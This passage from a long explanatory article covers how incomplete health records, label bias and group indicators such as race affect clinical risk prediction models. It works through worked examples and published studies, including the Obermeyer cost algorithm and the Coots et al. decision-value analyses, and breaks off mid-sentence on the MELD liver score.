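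Most models instead use data already on file. Insurance type is the most obvious choice, since coverage under Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, often lapses and restarts as people's circumstances change. Among people in All of Us who reported a traumatic brain injury or colorectal cancer, those with Medicaid had higher odds than those with private insurance of having no record of the condition (Mojtahedi, Bolourian and colleagues, 2026, *Discordance Between Electronic Health Records and Self-Reported Data*).

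Insurance type reflects more than access to care. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* tested a score that estimates the severity of organ failure in intensive care. Its AUC for predicting death was 0.82 for patients with Medicaid and 0.81 for those with private insurance, but 0.73 for those with Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over. If insurance type reflected only access, Medicaid patients should have had the worst predictions. The low AUC for Medicare patients is more likely due to their age. The score also overpredicted deaths among Medicaid patients and underpredicted them among Medicare patients, so a single indicator for public insurance would average two opposite errors. In *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data*, models of childhood obesity also performed slightly better for children with Medicaid than for children overall.

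A lack of insurance can also reflect how hospitals treat people. *The impact of payer status on hospital admissions* found that a hospital serving many poor patients was less likely to admit uninsured patients than insured ones, after accounting for demographics and earlier conditions. A model trained to predict admission would give uninsured patients lower risk scores, although they may be just as ill as insured patients.

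Good insurance does not guarantee a complete record either. *Continuity and Completeness of Electronic Health Record Data* examined diabetes diagnoses among people taking oral diabetes drugs in Taiwan, which has national health insurance. In the six months before their first recorded prescription for these drugs, the hospital system's own records showed type 2 diabetes for 3% of them, while linked insurance claims showed it for 68%.

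### Visit counts

Many models count how often a patient has used health care. Two common scores for predicting hospital readmission are examples: LACE counts past emergency visits, and HOSPITAL counts past admissions. According to *Machine Learning Prediction of 90-Day Readmission and Mortality in General Internal Medicine*, the two scores typically have AUCs of 0.60 to 0.68 in new patients. Those figures are for the whole scores, so they don't show how much the counts contribute.

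The number of visits a patient makes depends on both illness and access to care. Someone with three visits in a year may be sicker than someone with none, or may only find it easier to get an appointment. A model that treats more visits as a sign of higher risk will therefore tend to underestimate risk for people who stay away because of cost. Emergency visits can cause a model to overestimate risk, because people without a regular doctor may go to the emergency department for minor problems.

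### Continuity of records

A more direct measure is the share of a patient's care that appears in a given record system. Researchers can calculate it using insurance claims, which list visits to any provider that billed the insurer. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model*, linked records from a Florida network to Medicaid claims. On average, the network's records included about 20% of a patient's visits and hospital stays.

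Claims data are often unavailable, so Lee and colleagues built a model to predict from the records alone whether a patient's data were complete enough for research, defined as capturing at least 30% of their care. Their best model had an AUC of 0.77, and the number of outpatient visits was among its strongest predictors. Lee and colleagues note that the model cannot reliably distinguish a healthy person who rarely needs care from one who gets care elsewhere.

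The model also wrongly flagged 60% of Hispanic patients with sufficiently complete records as incomplete, compared with 35% of White and 25% of Black patients. A statistical correction lowered the rate to 46% for Hispanic patients but raised it to 50% for White patients. A separate correction meant to equalise the rates for Black and White patients raised them to 50% for Black patients and 53% for White patients. The corrections made the error rates more equal partly by raising them for groups the model had handled better.

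Kar, Bessette and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of electronic health record discontinuity on prediction modeling*, measured how incomplete records affect risk predictions. They studied Medicare patients with cardiovascular conditions in two Massachusetts networks, using 180,950 patients for training and 103,061 for testing. They predicted how complete each patient's records were, then built separate models for the fifth with the highest predicted completeness and for everyone else. For heart attack or stroke within a year, the AUC was 0.802 in the top fifth and 0.659 in the rest. They checked the predictions against claims as well as records.

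The same data show how an indicator for incomplete records could shift predictions in the wrong direction. In the test group, the network's own records showed a heart attack or stroke for 7.5% of patients with less complete records and 12.0% of those with more complete ones. Adding claims raised the rates to 26.8% and 20.0%. Without adjustment for other features, an indicator fitted to the network's records alone would lower the odds for patients with less complete records by about 40%, when it should raise them by about 46%.

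Kar and colleagues attribute the difference in AUC mainly to the completeness of the records, but the two sets of patients may also differ in how easy they are to rank by risk. Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*. Their model of long-term opioid use after surgery had an AUC of 0.93 for Black patients and 0.86 for White patients, although they expected it to be less accurate for Black patients because of worse care and data. When they compared Black patients with White patients who had similar characteristics, the AUC for the White patients rose to 0.88 or 0.89, and the difference was no longer significant. A group's AUC alone therefore doesn't show whether its records are good or bad.

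### Missing-data flags

Models can also learn from which measurements are missing. *Informative presence and observation in routine health data* describes a missing-data flag, a yes/no variable that equals 1 when a measurement is absent, for example when nobody has tested a patient's bilirubin. Doctors tend to order tests when they are worried, so a missing result can be a sign of good health. Filling the gap with an estimated value discards this information. According to *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* (2023), this reduces accuracy, especially for groups with more missing data.

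However, the flag's meaning depends on doctors' testing habits. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, illustrates this with 20,000 simulated patients whose risk depends on a test result and on a factor missing from the model. Patients who are low on both are the least likely to be tested, and about half have no result. On new patients tested according to the same habits, a model with a flag had an AUC of 0.699, compared with 0.663 for a model that had everyone's test result, because the flag also carried some information about the missing factor. When the simulated doctors instead skipped the test at random for half the patients, the AUC of the model with the flag fell to 0.541. Multiple imputation, which estimates missing results from the other data, did better under random testing (0.663) than under the old habits (0.622).

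Using a model can change which tests doctors order. Once doctors know that a missing test lowers a patient's score, they may order it more often, and the missing-test flag becomes less informative. A rule can also make recorded data less informative. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) gives the example of nurses who must tick a box for routine checks as part of their performance reviews, which could make a previously useful pattern meaningless. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* notes that a flag may only repeat a suspicion the doctor already had, as when a model predicts sepsis because someone has ordered a test for it.

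A flag for a missing test result can be misleading for people with low access to care. A regular patient may have no cholesterol result because the doctor saw no need for the test, while a patient who delays care may have none because the doctor never had the chance to order it. A model with one weight for the flag treats both missing results as the same sign of low risk, so it underestimates the second patient's risk. Assuming that a missing result is normal, which *Potential source of bias in AI models* describes as a common practice, causes the same error. An interaction term between the flag and access could correct it, but only in a health system that records access.

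## When the recorded outcome is wrong for one group

Incomplete records can distort the outcome a model predicts as well as the risk factors it uses. The All of Us diabetes model, for example, predicted recorded diagnoses, which may have missed cases among people who delay care. A recorded outcome used in place of the outcome of interest is called a proxy label. Label bias is the error that results when the difference between these two outcomes varies by group.

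Errors in the outcome are harder to repair than errors in a risk factor. If the outcome is recorded correctly, the data show how often each recorded value of a risk factor precedes it in each group, even when the risk factor is badly recorded. The data offer no such check on the outcome itself. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls this problem, known as label bias, "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning" and offers no perfect solution.

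### A model that copies underdiagnosis

Suppose groups A and B each have 10,000 people, and 1% of each group develops a disease. Doctors diagnose and record 90% of the cases in A but only 60% in B.

| Group | True cases | Recorded cases | Predicted without indicator | Predicted with indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 0.75% | 0.9% |
| B | 100 | 60 | 0.75% | 0.6% |

A model without a group indicator predicts the average recorded rate, 0.75%, for everyone. Against the records, its E/O ratio is 0.83 in A and 1.25 in B, so it seems to overpredict for B. Adding an indicator makes both ratios exactly 1. The corrected model will also pass a test on new patients from the same clinics, because those clinics will keep missing the same share of cases.

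The first model's ratio of predicted to true cases was 0.75 in both groups. Adding the group indicator raises it to 0.9 in A and lowers it to 0.6 in B. The model now gives people in B two thirds of the risk it gives people in A, although the two groups are equally likely to fall ill.

Label bias can also hide a real difference. If 1.5% of B developed the disease and doctors still recorded 60% of the cases, the recorded rate would be 0.9% in both groups. The indicator would get a weight of zero, and the analyst would conclude that the groups have the same risk.

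Underdiagnosis does less damage when it is equally common in both groups. If the records contained 60% of the cases in A and in B, every prediction would be too low, but the recorded difference between the groups would have the right sign and 60% of its real size. A group indicator would therefore still help. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that purely random errors in the recorded labels make a model look less accurate when it is tested on those labels, even if its real accuracy has not changed. Standard chest X-ray datasets have the most label errors among the oldest patients, so a model could seem to do worse for them than it really does.

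### The theorem

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, worked out when adding a feature makes predictions of the true outcome worse. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the recorded one, X the features already in the model, and Z the feature the analyst might add. The analyst has only Y′, so the models with and without Z both predict Y′. The prediction from the model with Z is Ŷ = E[Y′ | X, Z].

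They prove that the model without Z has a lower squared error on the true outcome if Ŷ and the true outcome have a negative covariance among people with the same X. When Z is a single feature that shifts predictions by a constant amount, leaving it out is better if, among people with the same X, Z is associated with the recorded and true outcomes in opposite directions, or is not associated with the true outcome at all.

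The theorem came from work on predicting crime, where arrests are used as a proxy for offences. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one from the more heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of offences. That person is less likely to offend again but more likely to be arrested again. The same reversal can occur in medical records. In the Massachusetts Medicare data, patients with less complete records had fewer recorded heart attacks and strokes but more actual ones. Before adjustment for other features, an indicator for incomplete records would therefore have lowered these patients' risk estimates when it should have raised them.

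Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also prove that adding features generally helps if the recorded outcome equals the true outcome plus independent noise. Adding features can do harm when the errors in the recorded outcome depend on the features or the group.

### The half-gap rule

The sign condition is sufficient but not necessary, so it misses some harmful features. An exact rule for squared error follows from the same algebra. Let M be the prediction without Z, which equals the average of Ŷ among people with the same X. For each person, the change in squared error from adding Z is:

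(Ŷ − Y)² − (M − Y)² = (Ŷ − M)² + 2(Ŷ − M)(M − Y)

Among people with the same X, M is constant. The first term on the right averages Var(Ŷ | X), and the second averages −2Cov(Ŷ, Y | X). Averaging over all patients gives:

error with Z − error without Z = E[Var(Ŷ | X)] − 2E[Cov(Ŷ, Y | X)]

Leaving the feature out is therefore better whenever E[Var(Ŷ | X)] is greater than 2E[Cov(Ŷ, Y | X)].

Suppose the added variable is a group indicator. Among people with the same X, the recorded rates in the two groups differ by r and the true rates by t, and neither gap varies with X. If a share q of those people belong to the group, the variance is q(1 − q)r² and the covariance is q(1 − q)rt. Adding the indicator helps only if r² < 2rt, so the true gap must have the same sign as the recorded gap and be more than half as large.

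The model without the indicator predicts no gap between similar people in the two groups, and the model with it predicts a gap of r. The model whose predicted gap is closer to the true gap has the lower error.

The next table varies the true incidence in B while keeping A's incidence at 1% and the recording rates at 90% and 60%. The gaps are A's rate minus B's, in percentage points.

| True incidence in B | Recorded incidence in B | True gap | Recorded gap | Does the indicator reduce error? |
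|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 0.42% | 0.3 | 0.48 | Yes |
| 0.8% | 0.48% | 0.2 | 0.42 | No |
| 1.0% | 0.60% | 0 | 0.30 | No |
| 1.2% | 0.72% | −0.2 | 0.18 | No |
| 2.0% | 1.20% | −1.0 | −0.30 | Yes |

In the second row, people in B really do have a lower risk, and the indicator correctly lowers their estimates, but by so much that leaving it out would be more accurate. The sign condition does not detect this case, and it also misses cases in the crime example. According to the equations in the paper, with the other effects at the values the researchers chose, analysts using the sign condition would leave out the neighbourhood only if its effect on behaviour were below about 0.09. Under the exact rule, they would leave it out up to about 0.38.

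The rule concerns the average error over everyone, which can hide harm to one group. In the first row, the model without the indicator predicts 0.66% for both groups, close to the real 0.7% for B. Adding the indicator lowers B's prediction to 0.42%. The average error falls only because A's predictions improve more than B's get worse.

### Costs in place of illness

The best-known case of label bias in medicine is an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's health care costs for the next year, and the health system treated the prediction as a measure of need.

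The algorithm predicted costs well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the system automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. They cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, which the researchers attribute to barriers to care and to how the health system treats Black patients.

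To estimate the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors could enrol patients at their own discretion, but they corrected little of this gap. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

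A race indicator would not have fixed the algorithm. Costs at a given score were only 3% to 4% higher for Black patients, both at the median and in the top 5% of scores, so an indicator trained on costs would have raised their estimates by about that much. The indicator could have done harm in a model with fewer features. If the only other feature were the number of chronic conditions, the indicator would have lowered the predicted cost for Black patients by about $1,801, even if they needed just as much care.

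Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested their theorem on a synthetic version of these data, which Obermeyer's team released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict future costs. The larger model used 150 predictors, covering current health, past costs, age, sex and race, and the smaller one used only the 128 that described current health. They then counted how many of the patients each model would enrol had at least three chronic conditions the following year. The smaller model enrolled more of these high-need patients, and more Black patients, at every programme size they tried, up to about 20,000 places.

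This supports the claim that extra features can hurt, but it gives little evidence about race alone. The smaller model dropped 22 predictors at once, and removing past costs could account for most of the improvement. The measure of need also relies on recorded diagnoses, which may be less complete for patients with poor access to care.

### Predicting admission from the emergency department

Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of race more cleanly in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*. They used 376,211 emergency department visits to a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019, 37.2% of which ended in admission. They trained two neural networks to predict admission from information available on arrival, including age, sex, vital signs, urgency and main complaint, and gave only one of them the patient's race. To keep chance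 differences in training from affecting the comparison, they gave both networks the same starting weights and sequence of data, then averaged the results of 50 repetitions.

The overall AUC was 0.838 without race and 0.839 with it. The table shows each group's results on the 112,864 visits held out from training. The shift is the average change in predicted probability from adding race.

| Group | Share admitted | Shift (points) | Sensitivity without race | Sensitivity with race | Specificity without race | Specificity with race |
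|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43.5% | +1.9 | 0.647 | 0.654 | 0.829 | 0.821 |
| Black | 28.4% | −3.1 | 0.535 | 0.432 | 0.886 | 0.929 |
| Hispanic | 25.1% | −5.0 | 0.489 | 0.389 | 0.899 | 0.943 |
| Asian | 31.1% | −1.2 | 0.580 | 0.545 | 0.899 | 0.911 |
| Other | 30.2% | −1.0 | 0.584 | 0.552 | 0.904 | 0.916 |

The paper's abstract gives different shifts: +3.2 points for White patients, −1.5 for Black patients and −3.0 for Hispanic patients. These come from a second analysis, in which the researchers repeated records from the smaller groups until every group was the same size. The abstract pairs them with effect sizes from the first analysis. In both analyses, adding race raised the predictions for White patients and lowered them for Black and Hispanic patients. When the researchers shuffled the race labels, the shifts nearly disappeared.

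Licoppe and colleagues warn that a model with race may underestimate Black and Hispanic patients' need for admission, but the fall in sensitivity does not establish this. Among Black patients, the model with race flagged about 735 fewer visits that ended in admission. It also raised about 774 fewer false alarms, and its accuracy was slightly higher (78.8% versus 78.6%). If the average prediction of the model with race matched Black patients' recorded admission rate of 28.4%, the model without race must have predicted about 31.5% on average, an E/O ratio of 1.11. The same calculation gives 1.20 for Hispanic patients. Measured against recorded admissions, adding race corrected an overprediction for both groups.

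Whether the correction is harmful depends on what admission measures. If doctors admitted the right patients, then Black patients with the same age, complaint and vital signs needed a bed less often, and the lower estimates are right. If doctors sent home Black patients whom they should have admitted, some of the 774 "false alarms" were correct, and the model that includes race reproduces the doctors' mistake. The shifts for Black and White patients differ by 5 points. If doctors admitted Black patients about 5 points less often than similar White patients, then by the half-gap rule, including race would improve predictions of real need only if Black patients' need was at least about 2.5 points lower.

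The study cannot settle this. *Bias in medical AI* points out that a clinical label often reflects one provider's subjective decision, and that nobody can say objectively whether a given discharge was correct. Licoppe and colleagues add that patients sometimes refuse admission or insist on it. The model also lacked patients' medical histories, so White patients may have had serious conditions that the arrival data did not show. A useful test would compare Black and White patients who had the same predicted risk and were sent home. If a larger share of the Black patients died or came back seriously ill within a few days, admission would understate their need.

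### Outcomes that treatment has changed

A recorded outcome can be accurate and still be the wrong one to predict. Doctors need to know a patient's risk without the drug, but some recorded outcomes come from patients who took it. Treatment therefore distorts both what a model learns and checks of its accuracy.

Suppose everyone in groups A and B has a 10% risk without treatment, and a drug halves it. If doctors treat 60% of A and 20% of B, the recorded rates are 7% in A and 9% in B. A group indicator fits this difference exactly, although the groups have the same untreated risk. Here the bias works against the group that received better care. A doctor who treats patients at a predicted risk of 7.5% or more would stop treating A, whose rate is lower only because of the treatment.

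*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* estimates untreated outcomes with a method that statisticians call doubly robust estimation, which combines two models. One predicts the untreated risk, m, and the other predicts the probability of treatment, e. If D is 1 for treated patients and 0 for others, the usual form of the estimate is:

m + (1 − D)(Y − m)/(1 − e)

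For a treated patient, the second term is zero and the estimate is m. For an untreated patient, the second term corrects m using the real outcome, and dividing by 1 − e lets that patient also represent similar patients who received treatment. The average of these estimates is right if either model is right. If the first model wrongly predicted an untreated risk of 5% in group A, the 40% of patients without treatment would still have a 10% event rate. The 5-point difference, divided by 0.4 and averaged over the whole group, adds the missing 5 points. If the second model is wrong but m is right, the corrections average to zero.

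Both models must still include every reason for treatment that also affects the outcome. This was not a problem in the heart attack trial that the paper analyses, because its 30,510 patients were randomly assigned to one of two clot-dissolving drugs. In ordinary care, doctors may base treatment on signs of illness that nobody records, and no formula can recover that information.

Risk models can change the outcomes that later models learn from. If a hospital acts on a model's warnings and prevents some deaths, its records will show high-risk patients surviving. Vaid and colleagues (2023) state in a figure caption, reproduced by Newswise, that future models trained on such data perform worse. If staff respond to warnings more often for one group, a group indicator in the next model will lower that group's estimated risk.

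### Unequal testing

A disease that only a test can detect goes unrecorded in patients who are not tested. Analysts often count untested patients as negative, so the label partly depends on who was tested. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* examines this problem using matched emergency department visits.

In the study of urine tests at children's hospitals, the infection rate among tested children was about 1.4 times as high for White children as for Black children. Doctors also tested a larger share of White children, so counting every untested child as negative raises the apparent ratio to 1.9, with rates of 1.06% for White children and 0.55% for Black children.

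The true ratio is 1.9 if doctors tested every infected child, and 1.4 if untested children had infections as often as tested ones. It could be lower still if doctors were more likely to miss infections in Black children. A model trained only on tested children avoids counting missing tests as negative results, but its estimates may be wrong for the kinds of children doctors rarely test.

### Repairs

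The most direct fix is to train the model on a better outcome measure. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the same features, excluding race, and changed only the outcome each one predicted. The table shows the share of each outcome that occurred among the patients each model placed in the top 3% of risk.

| Outcome the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
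|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, while the share of avoidable costs hardly changed. The algorithm's manufacturer then repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing the outcome to an index that combined health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Like the original model, the new one did not use race.

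Choosing a better outcome to predict may not remove every difference between groups. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared outcome labels using a measure of how easily a model can learn from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, Black and White patients differed significantly on this measure when the label was cost but not when it was chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, they differed with every label.

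Where possible, analysts can choose an outcome that depends little on anyone's judgement. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* gives an example from criminal justice, where arrests for violent crime may be less racially biased than arrests for drug crime. The medical equivalent would be to predict death or kidney failure instead of admission or a diagnosis code. To help analysts judge existing labels, *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends that dataset documentation explain who created each label and how, and warn about labels that depend on individual judgement or stand in for something else.

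If the true outcome is expensive to measure, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring it in a sample of patients and using that sample to choose the model's features. This works best for common outcomes. In the example where both groups have a true incidence of 1%, the recorded gap is 0.3 points, so the analyst needs to know whether the true gap is above 0.15 points. Estimating the gap that precisely would require fully testing about 34,000 people in each group.

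They also suggest trying a range of assumptions about how the recorded outcome relates to the true one. Suppose an analyst sees recorded rates of 0.9% in A and 0.6% in B and is confident that doctors record 90% of the cases in A. The true rate in A is then 1%, and the indicator reduces error only if the true rate in B is below 0.85%, which means that doctors record more than about 71% of B's cases. The analyst therefore needs only good evidence about whether that share is above or below 71%.

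If the recording rates are known, the analyst can divide each group's predictions by its own rate. The predictions of 0.9% and 0.6% then both become 1%, the true incidence. This uses group membership to correct for underdiagnosis, but the analyst must update the rates whenever diagnosis changes. If doctors began to record 90% of B's cases and the analyst refitted the model but still divided by 0.6, the estimate for B would rise to 1.5%.

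## How much the indicator changes decisions, and who gains

Manski argues for using any characteristic that helps to predict illness, but that argument does not establish how much knowing a patient's group is worth. A group indicator changes the prediction for every member of the group, but a patient benefits only if the new prediction leads to a different decision.

### What treating a patient is worth

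Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, assign a value to each possible result of a decision. Treating someone who has the disease, or would otherwise get it, brings a benefit of 1. Treating anyone costs c on the same scale, which covers side effects, money and lost time. Not treating is worth 0. A patient with the disease therefore gains 1 − c from treatment, and a patient without it loses c. For a patient whose risk is r, the expected value of treatment is:

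r(1 − c) − (1 − r)c = r − c

Treatment is worthwhile if r is greater than c. Coots and colleagues call r = c the point of indifference, because treating and not treating are then worth the same. If a guideline sets its threshold t at that point, c equals t and treating a patient is worth r − t. The net benefit is the sum of r − t over everyone treated, divided by the size of the whole population. The formula based on true and false positives gives a result 1/(1 − t) times as large, which is 8% more at a threshold of 7.5%.

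Consider two patients from a group whose risk a model underestimates, with a threshold of 7.5% for statins.

| Patient | Real risk | Prediction without indicator | Value of treatment | Decision without indicator | Gain from indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the threshold | 8% | 7% | 0.08 − 0.075 = 0.005 | No statin | 0.005 |
| Far above it | 20% | 16% | 0.20 − 0.075 = 0.125 | Statin | 0 |

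The indicator changes the decision for the patient at 8%, who has little to gain or lose from a statin. The patient at 20% has 25 times as much to gain, but gets a statin under either model, so the indicator only corrects that patient's prediction by 4 points.

The total gain therefore shrinks quickly as the model's error gets smaller. Suppose that each percentage point of risk near the threshold contains 3% of the group, and the model underestimates everyone's risk by 1 point. Patients with real risks between 7.5% and 8.5% then miss treatment. They make up 3% of the group and lose 0.005 each on average, for a total of 1.5 per 10,000 members. With an error of 2 points, twice as many patients would miss treatment and their average loss would double, for a total of 6 per 10,000.

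### Heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer

Coots and colleagues measured the gain for three race-aware models that US guidelines or agencies had recommended. The 2013 pooled cohort equations, which PREVENT replaced, estimate the ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke. They have separate versions for Black and White patients, and doctors used the White version for everyone else. The other two models are National Cancer Institute calculators that estimate the five-year risks of breast cancer and, for people who have smoked, lung cancer.

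For the first two diseases, the researchers used a national health survey from 2011 to 2018. For lung cancer, they used a screening trial with about 54,000 participants. Around 90% of them were non-Hispanic White, so the researchers reweighted the sample to match Americans aged 40 to 80 by age, gender and race.

One study lacked the data to train new models without race, so it derived race-unaware predictions from the race-aware ones. For lung cancer, it calculated each person's risk as if the person were White, Black, Hispanic and Asian, then averaged the four results, weighting each by how likely that group was given the person's other features. The same method can change who is offered a statin. Suppose a patient's predicted cardiovascular risk is 9% as a Black person and 6% as a White person, and 20% of people with the same other features are Black and the rest White. The race-unaware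 prediction is 6.6%, so a Black patient with these features would fall below the 7.5% threshold for a statin, while the race-aware prediction would be above it.

These averages were badly miscalibrated relative to the race-aware models. They underestimated the risk of cardiovascular disease and lung cancer for Black people. They overestimated breast and lung cancer risk for Asian people, and lung cancer risk for Hispanic people. Predictions for White people barely changed, because White people are the majority and contribute most to the average.

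| Disease | Threshold | Decision | People with the same decision either way | Net benefit without race, per 10,000 | Gain from adding race, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | 7.5% | Statin | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer | 1.67% | Preventive drug | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer | 2.0% | CT scan | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

A gain of 2.0 per 10,000 equals giving two more people in every 10,000 the full benefit of treatment with no downside. Adding race raises the net benefit by about 0.5% for cardiovascular disease, 1% for lung cancer and 4% for breast cancer. Dividing each gain by the number of changed decisions gives the average distance from the threshold for the patients whose decisions changed, which was about 1 percentage point for statins, 0.35 points for lung scans and 0.16 points for breast cancer drugs.

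The largest gains went to the groups whose risk the averages misjudged most: Black people for cardiovascular disease, Asian women for breast cancer and Hispanic people for lung cancer. No group gained more than 17 per 10,000 from any model. Only some of these gains came from extra treatment. Asian women and Hispanic people gained mainly by avoiding drugs and scans that would probably do them more harm than good.

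The share of changed decisions can be much larger elsewhere. Adding race to the advanced breast cancer model moved about a third of Black women into the intermediate or high category, because many of them had estimates not far below the cutoff.

Coots and colleagues also checked their assumption that treatment benefits every ill patient equally. Younger patients may gain more years of life, but the patients correctly selected by one kind of model had almost the same ages as those correctly selected by the other. The result would change more if treatment worked better in one group than in another, because each group would then have its own point of indifference and knowing a patient's group would be more useful.

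### What the study assumes

The calculation treats the race-aware predictions as the real risks, so it counts every changed decision as an improvement. Suppose the race-unaware model predicts a 7% risk for a patient and the race-aware model predicts 8%. The calculation counts the resulting statin prescription as a gain of 0.005. If the patient's real risk is 6.5%, the prescription is a loss of 0.01.

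Coots and colleagues warn that such losses are most likely where label bias exaggerates the difference between groups. They add that a race-unaware model trained from scratch, with other features that correlate with race, might be less miscalibrated than their averages. Both points suggest that the real gains are smaller than the table shows. But the gains could also be larger than shown if the race-aware models understate the real differences between groups.

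The small gains also depend on patients at the treatment threshold being indifferent between treatment and no treatment. The 7.5% threshold for statins comes from a 2018 guideline, and the 2026 guideline recommends them at 5%. The two thresholds apply to different risk equations, so they are not directly comparable, but a guideline's threshold can be wrong. If patients were indifferent at 5% but doctors treated at 7.5%, an untreated patient with a risk of 8% would lose 0.03, six times the loss in the first table. Guidelines with several thresholds, for low, medium and high risk, would also give an indicator more chances to change a decision.

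### Diabetes screening

The same pattern appears in diabetes screening, where leaving out race distorts some predictions more. In their earlier study, Coots and colleagues set the cost of a screening test at 1 and the benefit of finding diabetes at 70. Screening a patient with risk r is therefore worth 70r − 1, which is zero at a risk of about 1.4%, close to the recommended threshold of 1.5%.

*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) describes two hypothetical patients for whom a model based only on age and body mass index (BMI) predicts diabetes risk inaccurately. A 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5 has a predicted risk of 1.15%, so screening is not recommended, but close to 2% of such patients have diabetes. Screening would be worth 70 × 0.02 − 1 = 0.4 times the cost of a test, or $40 if a test costs $100 in money and time. A 40-year-old White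 patient with a BMI of 20.5 has a predicted risk of 1.9% and is screened, although only 1.3% of such patients have diabetes. This test loses $9, because 70 × 0.013 − 1 = −0.09.

Adding race and ethnicity is worth about $1.50 per person on average. The next table gives the gain by group. Its last column converts the dollars to the scale of the three-disease study, where the benefit of finding a case is 1.

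| Group | People with the same decision either way | Gain per person | Gain per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 84% | $7.77 | 11 |
| White | 93% | $1.60 | 2.3 |
| Hispanic | 96% | $0.05 | 0.07 |
| Black | 97% | $0.04 | 0.06 |

Asian patients gain by getting tests they would have missed, and White patients gain by avoiding unnecessary ones. Black and Hispanic patients gain almost nothing, although the model without race underestimates their risk too, because their corrections are smaller and most of these patients are above the threshold anyway. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues analyzed the same survey slightly differently and found that using the model without race would wrongly leave nearly 14% of Asian patients unscreened and wrongly screen about 9% of White patients.

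Correct predictions still lead to unequal screening rates. With race in the model, 93% of Asian patients and 76% of White patients have a predicted risk above the 1.5% screening threshold. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues calculate that screening the riskiest 85% of every group would require raising the threshold to about 2.5% for Asian patients and lowering it to about 1% for White patients. This would harm some patients in both groups, because an Asian patient with a risk of 2.4% would miss a test worth $68 and a White patient with a risk of 1.1% would get one that loses $23.

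Sharad Goel, who worked on all three studies, told the Harvard Kennedy School that both sides of the debate make statistical errors. In his view, opponents of race terms overlook the predictive power that race adds, and supporters assume that added information must be worth a lot.

### When there is not enough treatment for everyone

The gains are small because patients near the threshold have little to gain or lose from treatment. But when treatment is scarce, the cutoff depends on how many people can be treated, and patients just below it may have a great deal to gain.

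Coots and colleagues examine a case where statins are limited to the riskiest quarter of people, those with a cardiovascular risk above 12%. Adding race would then raise the net benefit for Black patients by about 80 per 10,000, from 533 without it. In the diabetes study, they consider screening only the riskiest half of Americans, which would put the cutoff at about 6%. The gain for racial minorities would then be roughly ten times as large as under the usual threshold. Scarcity does not always increase the gain, since adding race to the breast cancer model brought little benefit at any cutoff.

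These gains go to particular groups. If the number of places is fixed, one patient can gain a place only if another loses one. For example, if one statin prescription is left and two patients are close to the 12% cutoff, only one can get it.

| Patient | Real risk | Prediction without race | Value of a statin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 13% | 11% | 0.055 |
| White | 11.5% | 12.5% | 0.040 |

Adding race to the model moves the statin from the White patient to the Black patient, who gains 0.055 while the White patient loses 0.040. The population gains only the difference in their risks, 0.015. Scarcity increases what each patient can gain or lose much more than it increases the total gain. It also makes a wrong indicator more harmful, because a patient whom the model wrongly moves below the cutoff loses a valuable treatment.

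### Extra points for women waiting for a liver

Kidney and liver transplant waiting lists ration organs in this way every day. In the United States, a score called MELD (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease) ranks liver patients aged 12 and over by their risk of dying within 90 days without a transplant. Scores run from 6 to 40. Blood type, distance from the donor hospital and waiting time also affect who is offered an organ.

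One of the score's inputs is creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Women tend to have less muscle and so produce less creatinine. A woman with the same creatinine level as a man therefore tends to have worse kidneys, and the score underestimated her risk. Cafarella (2022), in *Improving Liver Allocation*, a briefing for the network that runs US organ allocation (OPTN), cites research that women had 1 to 2.4 fewer points than men with similar kidney function. The network adopted a new version, MELD 3.0, on 13 July 2023:

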